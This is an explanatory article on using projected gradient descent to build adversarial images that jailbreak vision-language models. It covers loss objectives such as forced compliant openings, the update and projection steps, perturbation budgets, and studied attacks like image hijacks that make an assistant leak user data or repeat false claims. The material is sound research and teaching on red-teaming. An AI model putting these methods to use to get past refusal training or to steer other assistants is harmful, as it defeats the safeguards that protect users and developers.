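# Projected gradient descent as a jailbreak method against multimodal language models

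## How multimodal language models work and why their inputs can be attacked

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method for finding an input that pushes a neural network towards a chosen result. It changes the input in small steps, choosing the direction of each step from the network's gradients, which measure how much the result would change if each input value changed slightly. If a step takes the input outside a permitted set, such as images that look almost the same as a given photograph, PGD moves it back. The method became a standard test of image classifiers after 2017. In mid-2023, several research groups applied it to language models that accept images and found that an optimised image could make the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

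### From pixels to next-token probabilities

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. According to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a typical VLM has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of feature vectors; a projector, which converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words; and the language model itself. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a fixed table. The projector produces vectors of the same length as these embeddings, so the language model can process the image and text together.

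Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, an open VLM that many of the attack papers later used and that the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as the minimal template for the design. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained to match images with text. For an image $\mathbf{X}_v$ the encoder computes features $\mathbf{Z}_v = g(\mathbf{X}_v)$, and a single trainable matrix does the projecting:

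$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{Z}_v$$

The result is a series of vectors, usually called visual tokens, each as long as a word embedding. They enter the language model beside the embeddings of the text, as one sequence, which in the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) is $[\tilde{v}_1, \ldots, \tilde{v}_{N_V}, t_1, \ldots, t_{N_T}]$, with $\tilde{v}$ for the image and $t$ for the text. From this sequence the language model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate an answer it picks a token, appends it and computes again. For a single exchange, the probability of a complete answer $\mathbf{X}_a$ of $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

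$$p(\mathbf{X}_a \mid \mathbf{X}_v, \mathbf{X}_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid \mathbf{X}_v, \mathbf{X}_{\text{instruct}}, x_{<i})$$

The image appears in every factor. Each operation between the pixels and these probabilities is differentiable, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate how making one pixel slightly brighter would change the probability of a particular answer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built a differentiable chain from the pixels to the language model's output scores in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. Given such a chain, a gradient attack on images needs little more than a choice of answer.

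The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) still follows this design. It has a vision encoder, a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token, and a language model, but it also passes features from several depths of the encoder directly into the language model's layers. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several exceptions to the design. Flamingo gives the language model extra attention layers for drawing on image features, Fuyu drops the vision encoder and feeds image patches directly into the language model, and Chameleon turns the image into discrete codes. Gradients pass through Flamingo and Fuyu much as they do through LLaVA, but Chameleon's conversion to codes interrupts them, so the discussion of pixels below applies less well to Chameleon.

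### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token of text that comes largely from the internet, including toxic text. Developers then train the model further. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote, and a preference stage, in which people rank or score responses and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. One aim of the preference stage is harmlessness, which includes declining instructions that could lead to harm. Refusal training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce output that refusal training aims to prevent. *Visual Adversarial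 Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to the unlocking of restricted phones. When that paper was written, most jailbreaks were prompts that people composed by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a role.

It is not well understood why refusal training fails. Peláez-González and colleagues suggest three causes: the model may favour helpfulness where it conflicts with harmlessness, the safety data may not cover a particular kind of request, or the data may cover it so thinly that a small change to the input makes the model comply. The last two look especially relevant to images. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA, they first trained only the projection matrix on 595,000 image-text pairs, then tuned the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning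 questions about pictures. None of these categories is meant to teach refusal. LLaVA presumably inherits its refusals from the underlying text-only chat model, which was trained without visual tokens.

The later tuning may even weaken the inherited refusals. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that a version of LLaVA complied with 4% of harmful requests when the accompanying image was an unaltered picture of the Eiffel Tower. They guessed that visual fine-tuning had undone some of the language model's safety training. This guess concerns one open model from 2023, and developers can add refusals of harmful image-and-text requests to the training data.

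### Adversarial examples and the origin of PGD

Hand-written jailbreaks work by persuasion or disguise. An adversarial example is instead an input optimised to make a neural network misbehave, whether or not the input means anything to a person. Researchers first studied adversarial examples on image classifiers, where a change too small to notice can make the classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly.

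PGD owes its standing in this field to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose aim was defensive. They wanted classifiers with a stated guarantee, so they wrote the problem as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

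Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker picks whichever change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ raises the loss most, and the trainer picks the weights that keep the loss low despite this change. PGD takes many steps towards the inner maximum, returning to the permitted set after each, whereas an earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, took only one.

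The inner problem has many local maxima, so there was no reason to expect a simple stepwise method to solve it well. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The end points lay far apart, yet their loss values were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and called it a "universal" first-order adversary. They meant universal among attack methods, whereas in the jailbreak literature a universal input is one that works across many requests to the same model. Their experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), so they do not settle how close PGD comes to the best attack on a VLM. The results did lead researchers to adopt PGD as the default test. Training against PGD also helped as a defence, but the best CIFAR-10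 network still classified only 46% of the photographs correctly under the strongest attack.

### Why pixels suit gradients and tokens do not

A colour value in an ordinary image takes one of 256 levels, which is close enough to continuous for an attacker to adjust it using the gradient. If the gradient indicates that a value should rise slightly, the attacker can raise it and still have an image. Bailey and colleagues rounded their finished images to whole levels, and the attacks still worked.

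Text can't be changed in such small steps, because tokens come from a fixed list with nothing in between. The gradient still gives a direction in embedding space, but a small step in that direction usually lands on a vector that belongs to no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token's vector can undo the improvement.

Qi and colleagues note that an image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, and has about $10^{362507}$ possible values, whereas 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow $10^{128}$ combinations. Both sets are too large to search exhaustively, so the attacker's advantage with images comes from having many more values to adjust, together with a gradient that gives a direction for all of them at once. When Qi and colleagues ran a discrete search for text tokens against the same objective as their image attack, it took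 about twelve times the computation.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to make an adversarial image by searching for one whose encoding matches the embedding of a text prompt. They failed, and attributed this to the "modality gap": the image encoder and the word embeddings come from different models, and their outputs fall in different regions of the embedding space. Bailey and colleagues ran into the same obstacle. Both groups succeeded by optimising the image for the model's output instead, which suggests that these images work through vectors unlike those of any text.

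Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks of the time, and both did badly against a chat model. ARCA searches over discrete tokens, and GBDA applies gradient descent to a softened version of the token choice. Each could change up to 30 tokens of a user's message to try to make the model output one to three toxic tokens. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no refusal training. Against Vicuna, a chat model whose tuning discourages toxic output, ARCA succeeded 6% or 8% of the time, depending on where in the message the changed tokens were, and GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time.

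Results like these could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To tell which, the same group built test cases that were guaranteed to have a solution. They searched by brute force for token sequences that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely next token, then ran the attacks to see if they could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. When an attack misses most solutions known to exist, its failure against a model is poor evidence that the model is safe. The group tested only GPT-2 because brute force on larger models took too much compute, but GPT-2 was also the easiest target. PGD on images succeeded in every case the group tried on four VLM variants, and they conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too.

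Later work confirmed the conjecture, first through gradient-guided search over tokens and then through PGD itself. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) let each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of tokens and used projections to push each mixture towards a few candidates. Their attack matched the strongest discrete search with as little as a tenth of the computation. Gradient methods can therefore attack text too, though text is harder for them.

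### Two attackers, and the papers of 2023

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user talks to the model directly and wants output that the developer has forbidden. This user does not need to hide the attack, so the image can be visible noise. A malicious third party wants the model to act against an honest user, and plants an input where that user will load it, perhaps in an email that an AI assistant processes. The planted image may have to look ordinary, and it has to work with a question the attacker has never seen.

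Only the malicious user wants a jailbreak in the strict sense. A third party may just want the model to produce a false caption or a link to a fraudulent website. Refusal training does little to prevent this, because the same sentence would be harmless in another conversation.

The June 2023 papers mostly concern malicious users, but their experiments had different purposes. Qi and colleagues studied how adding vision affects a model's security. They optimised one image on 66 derogatory sentences and found that it also unlocked kinds of harm those sentences never mentioned. Carlini and colleagues tested refusal training itself, mostly without a particular practical adversary in mind. They asked whether a model that behaves well with ordinary users still does so on the worst input anyone can construct. They used images to prove that bad inputs exist, then used that result to cast doubt on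 text-only models. *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which Shayegani and colleagues published the same year, paired adversarial images with innocuous text and, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts, did not need the language model's weights.

Other studies assumed an honest user. In May 2023, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* had already examined attackers who could only query a VLM and wanted it to return a response of their choosing. It used images crafted on separate open models such as CLIP. In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues targeted the user directly, with images and audio clips that steer the conversation once someone asks about them. They repeated the fast gradient sign method without limiting the total change, so their method is closely related to PGD but has no projection step.

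Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, objected that honest users would notice image changes of unlimited size, so they restricted theirs to 1/255 or 4/255 of the pixel range, which is hardly visible. They used a refined form of PGD to make OpenFlamingo, an open reimplementation of Flamingo, caption ordinary photographs with a request to reset a password. The limit made the attack less reliable, and at 1/255 it mostly failed to produce a longer target sentence within the 500 steps their computing budget allowed.

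In September, Bailey and colleagues brought the two attackers into one framework. They considered a hypothetical assistant that holds private data, loads content from strangers and acts through software commands. The attacker could be a user who wants to remove the assistant's refusals, or a stranger who wants it to send the user's data elsewhere, display a chosen message or repeat a false fact. They used the same optimisation for both, changing only the target behaviour and the limits on the image.

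## The objective: which outputs the attack makes more likely

Attacks on VLMs adjust the image to minimise a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to answer with a chosen text, the target response. The attacker's choice of target determines what the image is meant to make the model do, and research groups have chosen targets in quite different ways.

### The loss, token by token

Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the text prompt that accompanies it and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for a target response of $T$ tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model answers with $y$:

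$$\ell(x; q, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, q) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(y_j \mid x, q, y_{<j})$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities given earlier into this sum. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches 0. The attack on image classifiers raised the loss on the correct label, whereas this attack lowers the loss on a text the attacker chooses. It changes only the image, not the model's weights.

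Each term in the sum depends on $y_{<j}$, the earlier tokens of the target, even if the model would have produced something else. This is teacher forcing, and its main advantage is that it takes less computation. Carlini and colleagues ultimately wanted a toxicity check to flag the model's whole answer. Optimising for that directly would mean generating the answer one token at a time and backpropagating through a separate pass of the model for every token. With a fixed target, a single pass gives all the terms.

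Suppose a target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is 4.61 + 0.11 + 0.11, or about 4.8. If the attacker raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 0.9. Almost all of the original loss came from the first token, where the model was likely to do something else, such as refuse. The second and third terms were small from the start, although the model would hardly ever have reached those tokens without being given the first one. This is a weakness of teacher forcing, because the average loss per token of a long target can be low even when the model still won't produce its opening.

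### Four ways to choose the target

The simplest target is a short opening. Carlini and colleagues chose a toxic phrase $t$ and looked for an image that makes the answer begin with it:

$$\min_{x} \; -\log p(t \mid x, q)$$

Here $q$ is an ordinary query from a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The loss ignores everything after $t$.

Qi and colleagues went further and removed the prompt. Their target was a small corpus of 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humankind in general:

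$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the permitted set of images. The sentences don't answer any request. The attacker adds a harmful request only after the image is finished, and puts the image before it.

A third design uses pairs of prompts and responses. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, minimised

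$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m} \log p_m(y_n \mid x, q_n)$$

where $q_n$ is a harmful request, $y_n$ a response that complies with it, and $m$ runs over the models under attack (often just one). They compared three kinds of pairs. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, supplied 416 pairs whose responses all open with "Sure" and then restate the request. Another 416 came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, which the researchers edited by hand so that the responses complied. The largest set had 48,000 synthetic pairs on 51 topics, with responses written by a language model and filtered by another. In all three they wanted targets that would be "harmful-yet-helpful", that is, of real use to someone with a harmful aim.

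The most general design comes from Bailey and colleagues, who started from a behaviour $B$, a function that assigns a target to every context $c$ (here, the text the model receives):

$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M^{\text{force}}(x, c, B(c)),\, B(c)\big)$$

$M^{\text{force}}$ gives the model's predictions under teacher forcing, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far those predictions are from the target. If $B(c)$ is a text, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss $\ell$ from above. If $B$ returns the same text for every context, the image is trained to make the model output that text. $B$ can also depend on the context, as it did when the group trained images to make the model copy the user's message into an email command.

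For a jailbreak, the ideal $B$ would return what the language model would have answered before its refusal training. An attacker may not have that earlier model, so Bailey and colleagues used the formulaic AdvBench responses instead. They reasoned that these targets discourage an immediate refusal, and that a model that doesn't refuse at the start often writes the rest by itself.

$B(c)$ can also be a set of probabilities. Bailey and colleagues used such targets in a method they call Prompt Matching. They recorded the next-token probabilities that the model gives when a chosen instruction precedes the context, then trained an image to reproduce them without the instruction. Texts would have made poor targets here, because an instruction to claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome leaves most answers unchanged, so the texts would hardly differ from ordinary ones. The probabilities carry more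 information. With no limit on the pixel changes, the model gave answers consistent with the false claim on 85% of 20 test questions when shown the trained image, against 0% for an untrained image.

### Why a forced opening often suffices

A target of only a few tokens can be enough to elicit pages of harmful text. Carlini and colleagues found that once a response begins harmfully, the model continues to produce harmful text without further control by the attacker.

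Later work on text-only models explains much of this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports an experiment that used no optimisation. The experimenters wrote the first few tokens of a harmful response and let the model continue. As they fixed more tokens, the likelihood of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. This suggests that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established that refusal training changes a model's token probabilities almost only at the start of its output.

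*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers three reasons for this concentration. People put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Developers penalise large departures from the original model to keep it useful, which favours a small change in a few places. Early tokens strongly influence the rest, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later words are easy to predict, so training on them changes the model little, even when the examples contain complete refusals. The same analysis implies that harmful text inserted in the middle of a response can also defeat refusal training, so the opening is a convenient weak point but probably not the only one.

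So an image that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing acts where refusal training has changed the model most. After the opening, the model behaves much as it would have without that training. If this is right, refusal training should make the attack only slightly harder. Consistent with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimising an image took about as many steps whether or not the VLM's language model had received safety training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because visual fine-tuning may already have weakened the refusals, as it perhaps did in LLaVA.

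Results from Bailey and colleagues support this. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for text tokens, on three of their target behaviours. It succeeded on 82% of jailbreak tests, but on only 13.5% of tests that required an exact message and on none that required the email command. The last two require the model to reproduce a text correctly to the end, whereas a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal.

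An attack can force the model to begin with the target text and still fail. Carlini and colleagues read some of the outputs from their text attacks and found a few in which Vicuna produced the abusive phrase and then took it back, in one case by claiming to be joking. Because the target had appeared, these outputs counted as successes under both the loss and the automatic check.

### Why one image works on many requests

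Schaeffer and colleagues point out that, in the older literature on adversarial examples, an attack is universal only if it succeeds on all possible inputs. Their own images are universal in the looser sense used for jailbreaks, meaning that each elicits many kinds of harmful output from the attacked model.

When the objective sums over many prompts, one image has to lower every term at once, so a change that helps with a single request lowers the total only a little. The image does best by exploiting what the requests have in common, which in AdvBench is a target response that opens by agreeing. The effect then carries over to requests outside the training set. One of the fixed-message images that Bailey and colleagues trained worked on all 1,000 held-out instructions. However, high success on held-out AdvBench requests is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because their targets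 follow the same formula as the training targets.

The result of Qi and colleagues is harder to explain, since their optimisation included no requests. They drew on prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by optimising a prompt on a few examples, without changing the model's weights. It can rival fine-tuning, which does change them. They observed that optimising an adversarial image is technically the same operation. On their account, the 66 sentences are examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the model generalises from them as it would from examples of any other task.

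They tested this with 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampling ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and judging the answers by hand. The corpus had touched on two of the categories, attacks on identity groups and hostility towards humankind. It contained nothing meant to elicit disinformation or instructions for violence and crime, but the image with no limit on pixel changes also raised success in these categories, from 48.9% to 91.1% for disinformation and from 50.1% to 84.0% for violence and crime. So the image did more than make the model recite the corpus. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of these requests when it saw an ordinary picture, so for these two categories the image strengthened an existing tendency.

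The generalisation was also uneven. In a second test, Qi and colleagues had the model continue 1,225 text openings known to provoke toxic language, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. The share containing identity attacks rose more than sixfold, from 2.7% to 17.4%. Profanity rose from 25.1% to 43.3%, and sexually explicit text only from 12.2% to 14.6%. The largest proportional increase was in the kind of text found in the image's corpus, which fits learning by example better than it fits the image simply switching refusals off.

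The text attack that Qi and colleagues ran on the same objective fits the analogy less well. Success on identity attacks rose from 26.2% to 58.5%, but success on violence and crime fell from 50.1% to 24.0%. Optimising an input on a harmful corpus therefore didn't guarantee universality. The text attack also ended with a higher loss than the image attacks, so a better optimiser might have generalised further, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

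Prompt Matching supports the more modest claim that an image can work like a prompt. Bailey and colleagues' image made LLaVA repeat that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and when they asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. The chosen instruction had not stated this, but the model inferred it, as it might have if given the instruction as text.

The prompt-tuning analogy doesn't settle how much the harmful content of the corpus matters. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless text accidentally weakened a model's refusals. If an optimised image acts like fine-tuning, some of its effect might come from disturbing the model, whatever the corpus contains. The shallowness of refusal training may also contribute. If refusals on every topic depend on the same few opening tokens, an input that makes those tokens unlikely for one topic will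 tend to do so for others.

### Does a lower loss mean a better attack?

Researchers optimise the loss because jailbreak success is hard to optimise directly. This makes sense only if lowering the loss makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed, and several experiments found cases where it did not.

Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak images succeeded on 92% of 100 held-back requests when each pixel change was limited to 8/255 or 16/255 of the range, but on only 64% when there was no limit. Every image that the limit allows is also available without it, so the unlimited attack could have reached a loss at least as low. From the failed answers, they suspected that the image had overfitted to the stand-in target, because the model reproduced the formulaic opening exactly and then did not answer the request. Their other results fit this explanation. The unlimited images succeeded every time on the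 two behaviours where the target text was itself the goal, the fixed message and the email command.

In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) optimised images on pairs of harmful requests and complying responses, saved images at different stages, and compared each image's loss with its attack success rate. Some low-loss images failed, while some with a moderately higher loss did better. The best results often came from images within a certain range of losses rather than the image with the lowest loss. The researchers report this pattern across models and types of harm.

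Hao and colleagues borrow the idea of flat minima from research on training neural networks. A minimum is sharp if a slight change in conditions raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss barely moves. An attacker optimises an image on some requests and then uses it on others, so conditions always change a little, and an image at a sharp minimum may stop working. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the supporting experiment, which varies the number of images the attack uses, they classify illegal activity and hate speech as the sharp cases and report that these needed fewer images than the flat ones, yet they conclude that flat minima need fewer. The overfitting that Bailey and colleagues describe would also produce a mismatch between loss and success, without any assumption about the shape of the minimum.

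Hao and colleagues found that the lowest loss need not be best, and built an attack called MLAI that uses several images with different losses for the same request. Its success rates of 77.75% on MiniGPT-4 and 82.80% on a version of LLaVA exceed those of the earlier attacks they compared. These figures don't cleanly test the finding, because MLAI also starts from pictures that match the topic of the request and gains from using more than one image. Filtering out images that resembled earlier ones reduced success on MiniGPT-4 by a reported 22.99%. The finding is better supported than the size of the advantage.

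The loss can also fall a long way without the attack succeeding. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on two models to produce a fixed message, then tested it on a third. The loss on the third model dropped from about 5 to between 3 and 4, but the model never produced the message. Schaeffer and colleagues tested an image on close relatives of the model they had optimised it on. The loss fell only slightly, but a language model's rating of how harmful and helpful the answers were rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Bailey and colleagues required an exact text for success, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted any sufficiently harmful answer.

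### What the loss leaves out

This last difference follows from the definition of the loss. Let $H$ be the set of all answers that a judge would count as harmful. A malicious user cares about the total probability of this set, which is at least as large as the probability of any one member:

$$\sum_{y' \in H} p(y' \mid x, q) \;\geq\; p(y \mid x, q) = e^{-\ell(x; q, y)} \qquad \text{for any } y \in H$$

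If the target is a complete harmful answer, a loss close to 0 guarantees that the attack works. But a high loss is weak evidence that it fails, because the model may comply in other words. This is normal for long targets. If a target has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole target has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, although the model might well write something equivalent nearly every time. Schaeffer and colleagues identify this as the drawback of cross-entropy as a measure, so they also sampled answers and had language models judge them. If the target is only a short opening, even a loss close to 0 doesn't guarantee success, because the model can write the opening and then retract it.

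The loss also does not measure the quality of an answer. Carlini and colleagues used an image to make a model give advice on a serious crime, but the advice was poor, which they attributed to the model's limited ability. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make their target responses useful by filtering synthetic responses for how much harm they could do. This makes useful-sounding text more likely, but a model without the relevant knowledge can imitate such text and still get the facts wrong.

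The loss has no term for the image's appearance. An attacker who needs the image to pass for an ordinary photograph must impose that condition separately, through the permitted set $\mathcal{B}$.

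## The update step, the projection and the perturbation budget

Each PGD update uses the loss and the permitted set $\mathcal{B}$, and an attack often repeats the update hundreds or thousands of times.

### One iteration

The attacker starts from an image $x^0$, which may be a photograph or random noise, with its colour values written as numbers between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, the model processes the current image, the prompt $q$ and the target response $y$, and the attacker computes the loss $\ell$ from the resulting token probabilities. The backward pass then works back through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to compute the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, which has one entry for each colour value. Raising a colour value slightly would raise the loss if its entry is positive and lower it if its entry is negative.

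The attacker then moves every colour value a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and brings the result back into the permitted set if it has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\Big(x^t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^t; q, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest image inside it. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because their attack raises the loss.

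PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, as the fast gradient sign method does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives that method by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. If the loss is linear and no value may change by more than a fixed amount, the best attack moves every value by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, however little each one contributes. PGD applies the same rule in smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

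The usual permitted set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The image must also remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1. Both conditions apply to each value separately, so projecting onto the ball and clipping to the valid range amount to a single operation:

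$$x_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(x_i,\, l_i),\, u_i\big), \qquad l_i = \max(0,\, x^0_i - \varepsilon), \quad u_i = \min(1,\, x^0_i + \varepsilon)$$

How many iterations an attack needs depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Carlini and colleagues stopped each run when it succeeded or reached 500 steps, and Schaeffer and colleagues needed fewer than 500 steps for each model they attacked. One working image shows that a model is vulnerable, but showing that a model resists attack is harder because a longer run might have succeeded. Strong attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations, using 8 of their 66 target sentences at a time, so each step followed an estimate of the full gradient.

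### A worked example with three inputs

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a model much simpler than a VLM. Take a logistic score, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and an offset, and converts the sum $s$ into a probability:

$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Let the input be $x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98)$, the weights $w = (4, -6, 2)$ and the offset $b = -4.96$. The attacker wants to raise $p$, so it minimizes the loss $-\log p$. The gradient of this loss with respect to $x$ is $-(1-p)\,w$, which at the start is $(-3.60, 5.40, -1.80)$. The step size is 0.04 and the budget is 0.06, so the first value may lie between 0.44 and 0.56 and the second between 0.14 and 0.26. The third may lie between 0.92 and 1, because valid values cannot exceed 1, although the budget alone would allow 1.04.

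| | Input | Score | Target probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.98) | −2.20 | 0.100 | 2.31 |
| After step 1 | (0.54, 0.16, 1.00) | −1.76 | 0.147 | 1.92 |
| After step 2 | (0.56, 0.14, 1.00) | −1.56 | 0.174 | 1.75 |

The first step raises the first and third values by 0.04 and lowers the second by 0.04, although their gradients differ by up to a factor of three. This gives $(0.54, 0.16, 1.02)$, and clipping brings the third value back to 1.00. The second step gives $(0.58, 0.12, 1.04)$, and all three values are out of bounds. The projection returns the first two to the edge of the budget, and clipping returns the third to 1.00.

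A third step would change nothing, because the gradient would push all three values further in the same directions and the projection would undo it. No input within the limits scores higher, since each value is already at the end of its range that raises the score most. A single step of 0.06 would have reached the same point. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the one-step sign method is exact for logistic regression in general. Several steps help only when the gradient changes along the way.

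### Why an image offers so much room

The three inputs could move the score by at most 0.64, which left the target probability below one in five. An image has far more inputs, and their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if $n$ weights have an average size of $m$, a budget of $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

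An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose each has a weight of size 0.001, which is 4,000 times smaller than the first weight in the toy example, and the budget is 16/255. The score can then move by 150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255, or about 9.4, if clipping to the range 0 to 1 doesn't limit any of the changes. This raises a target probability of 0.10 to above 0.99. With a budget of 1/255, the score moves by only 0.6 and the probability reaches about 0.17.

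The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the attacker changed every value by 16/255 but chose up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02 instead of 9.4. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that adding random noise to training examples is a very inefficient way to prepare a classifier for adversarial ones.

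The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead calculates how large a change is needed. For a linear classifier, it changes every input value by the same amount, twice the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which reverses the sign of the score. Raising the target probability from 0.10 to 0.90 this way would take changes of about 0.37 per value in the toy example, which is more than its third value can change. The image would need changes of 0.029, or roughly 7/255.

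Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear argument on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after the one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. They proposed that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. The one-step attack also succeeds on deep networks despite needing little computation, which supports this explanation.

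But real networks are not linear, and a VLM doesn't respond to its pixels with fixed weights like those in the example, so the figure of 9.4 illustrates how small effects accumulate and doesn't estimate any model's vulnerability. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a linear model would not allow. The larger the change, the less it lined up with that gradient. This is why PGD recalculates the gradient after every step. In their runs, the loss still rose steadily from each random starting point and levelled off after a few iterations.

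### Other limits on the image

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is conventional, but attackers can use other permitted sets for other purposes. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the straight-line distance between the two images, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x^0_i)^2}$, and the projection scales down the whole change until it fits. Changing all 150,528 values by 16/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 24. An $\ell_2$ limit of that size would also allow an attacker to turn a square of 14 × 14 pixels from black to white while changing nothing else, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255 forbids. The same change can therefore be small under one norm and large under the other, and neither may match how different the images look to a viewer.

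Theory suggests that an attack usually uses its full perturbation budget. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that, if the network is wide enough and the budget and step size are small enough, PGD under an $\ell_2$ limit will with high probability end on the surface of the ball of allowed perturbations, close to a local minimum of the attacker's loss.

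Carlini and colleagues used no effective budget. They started from random images with an arbitrarily large $\varepsilon$ and afterwards reported the $\ell_2$ distance, which averaged 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other three model variants. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ only by a factor of three to five. The distances are also upper bounds, since each run stopped at its first success and did not search for the nearest successful image.

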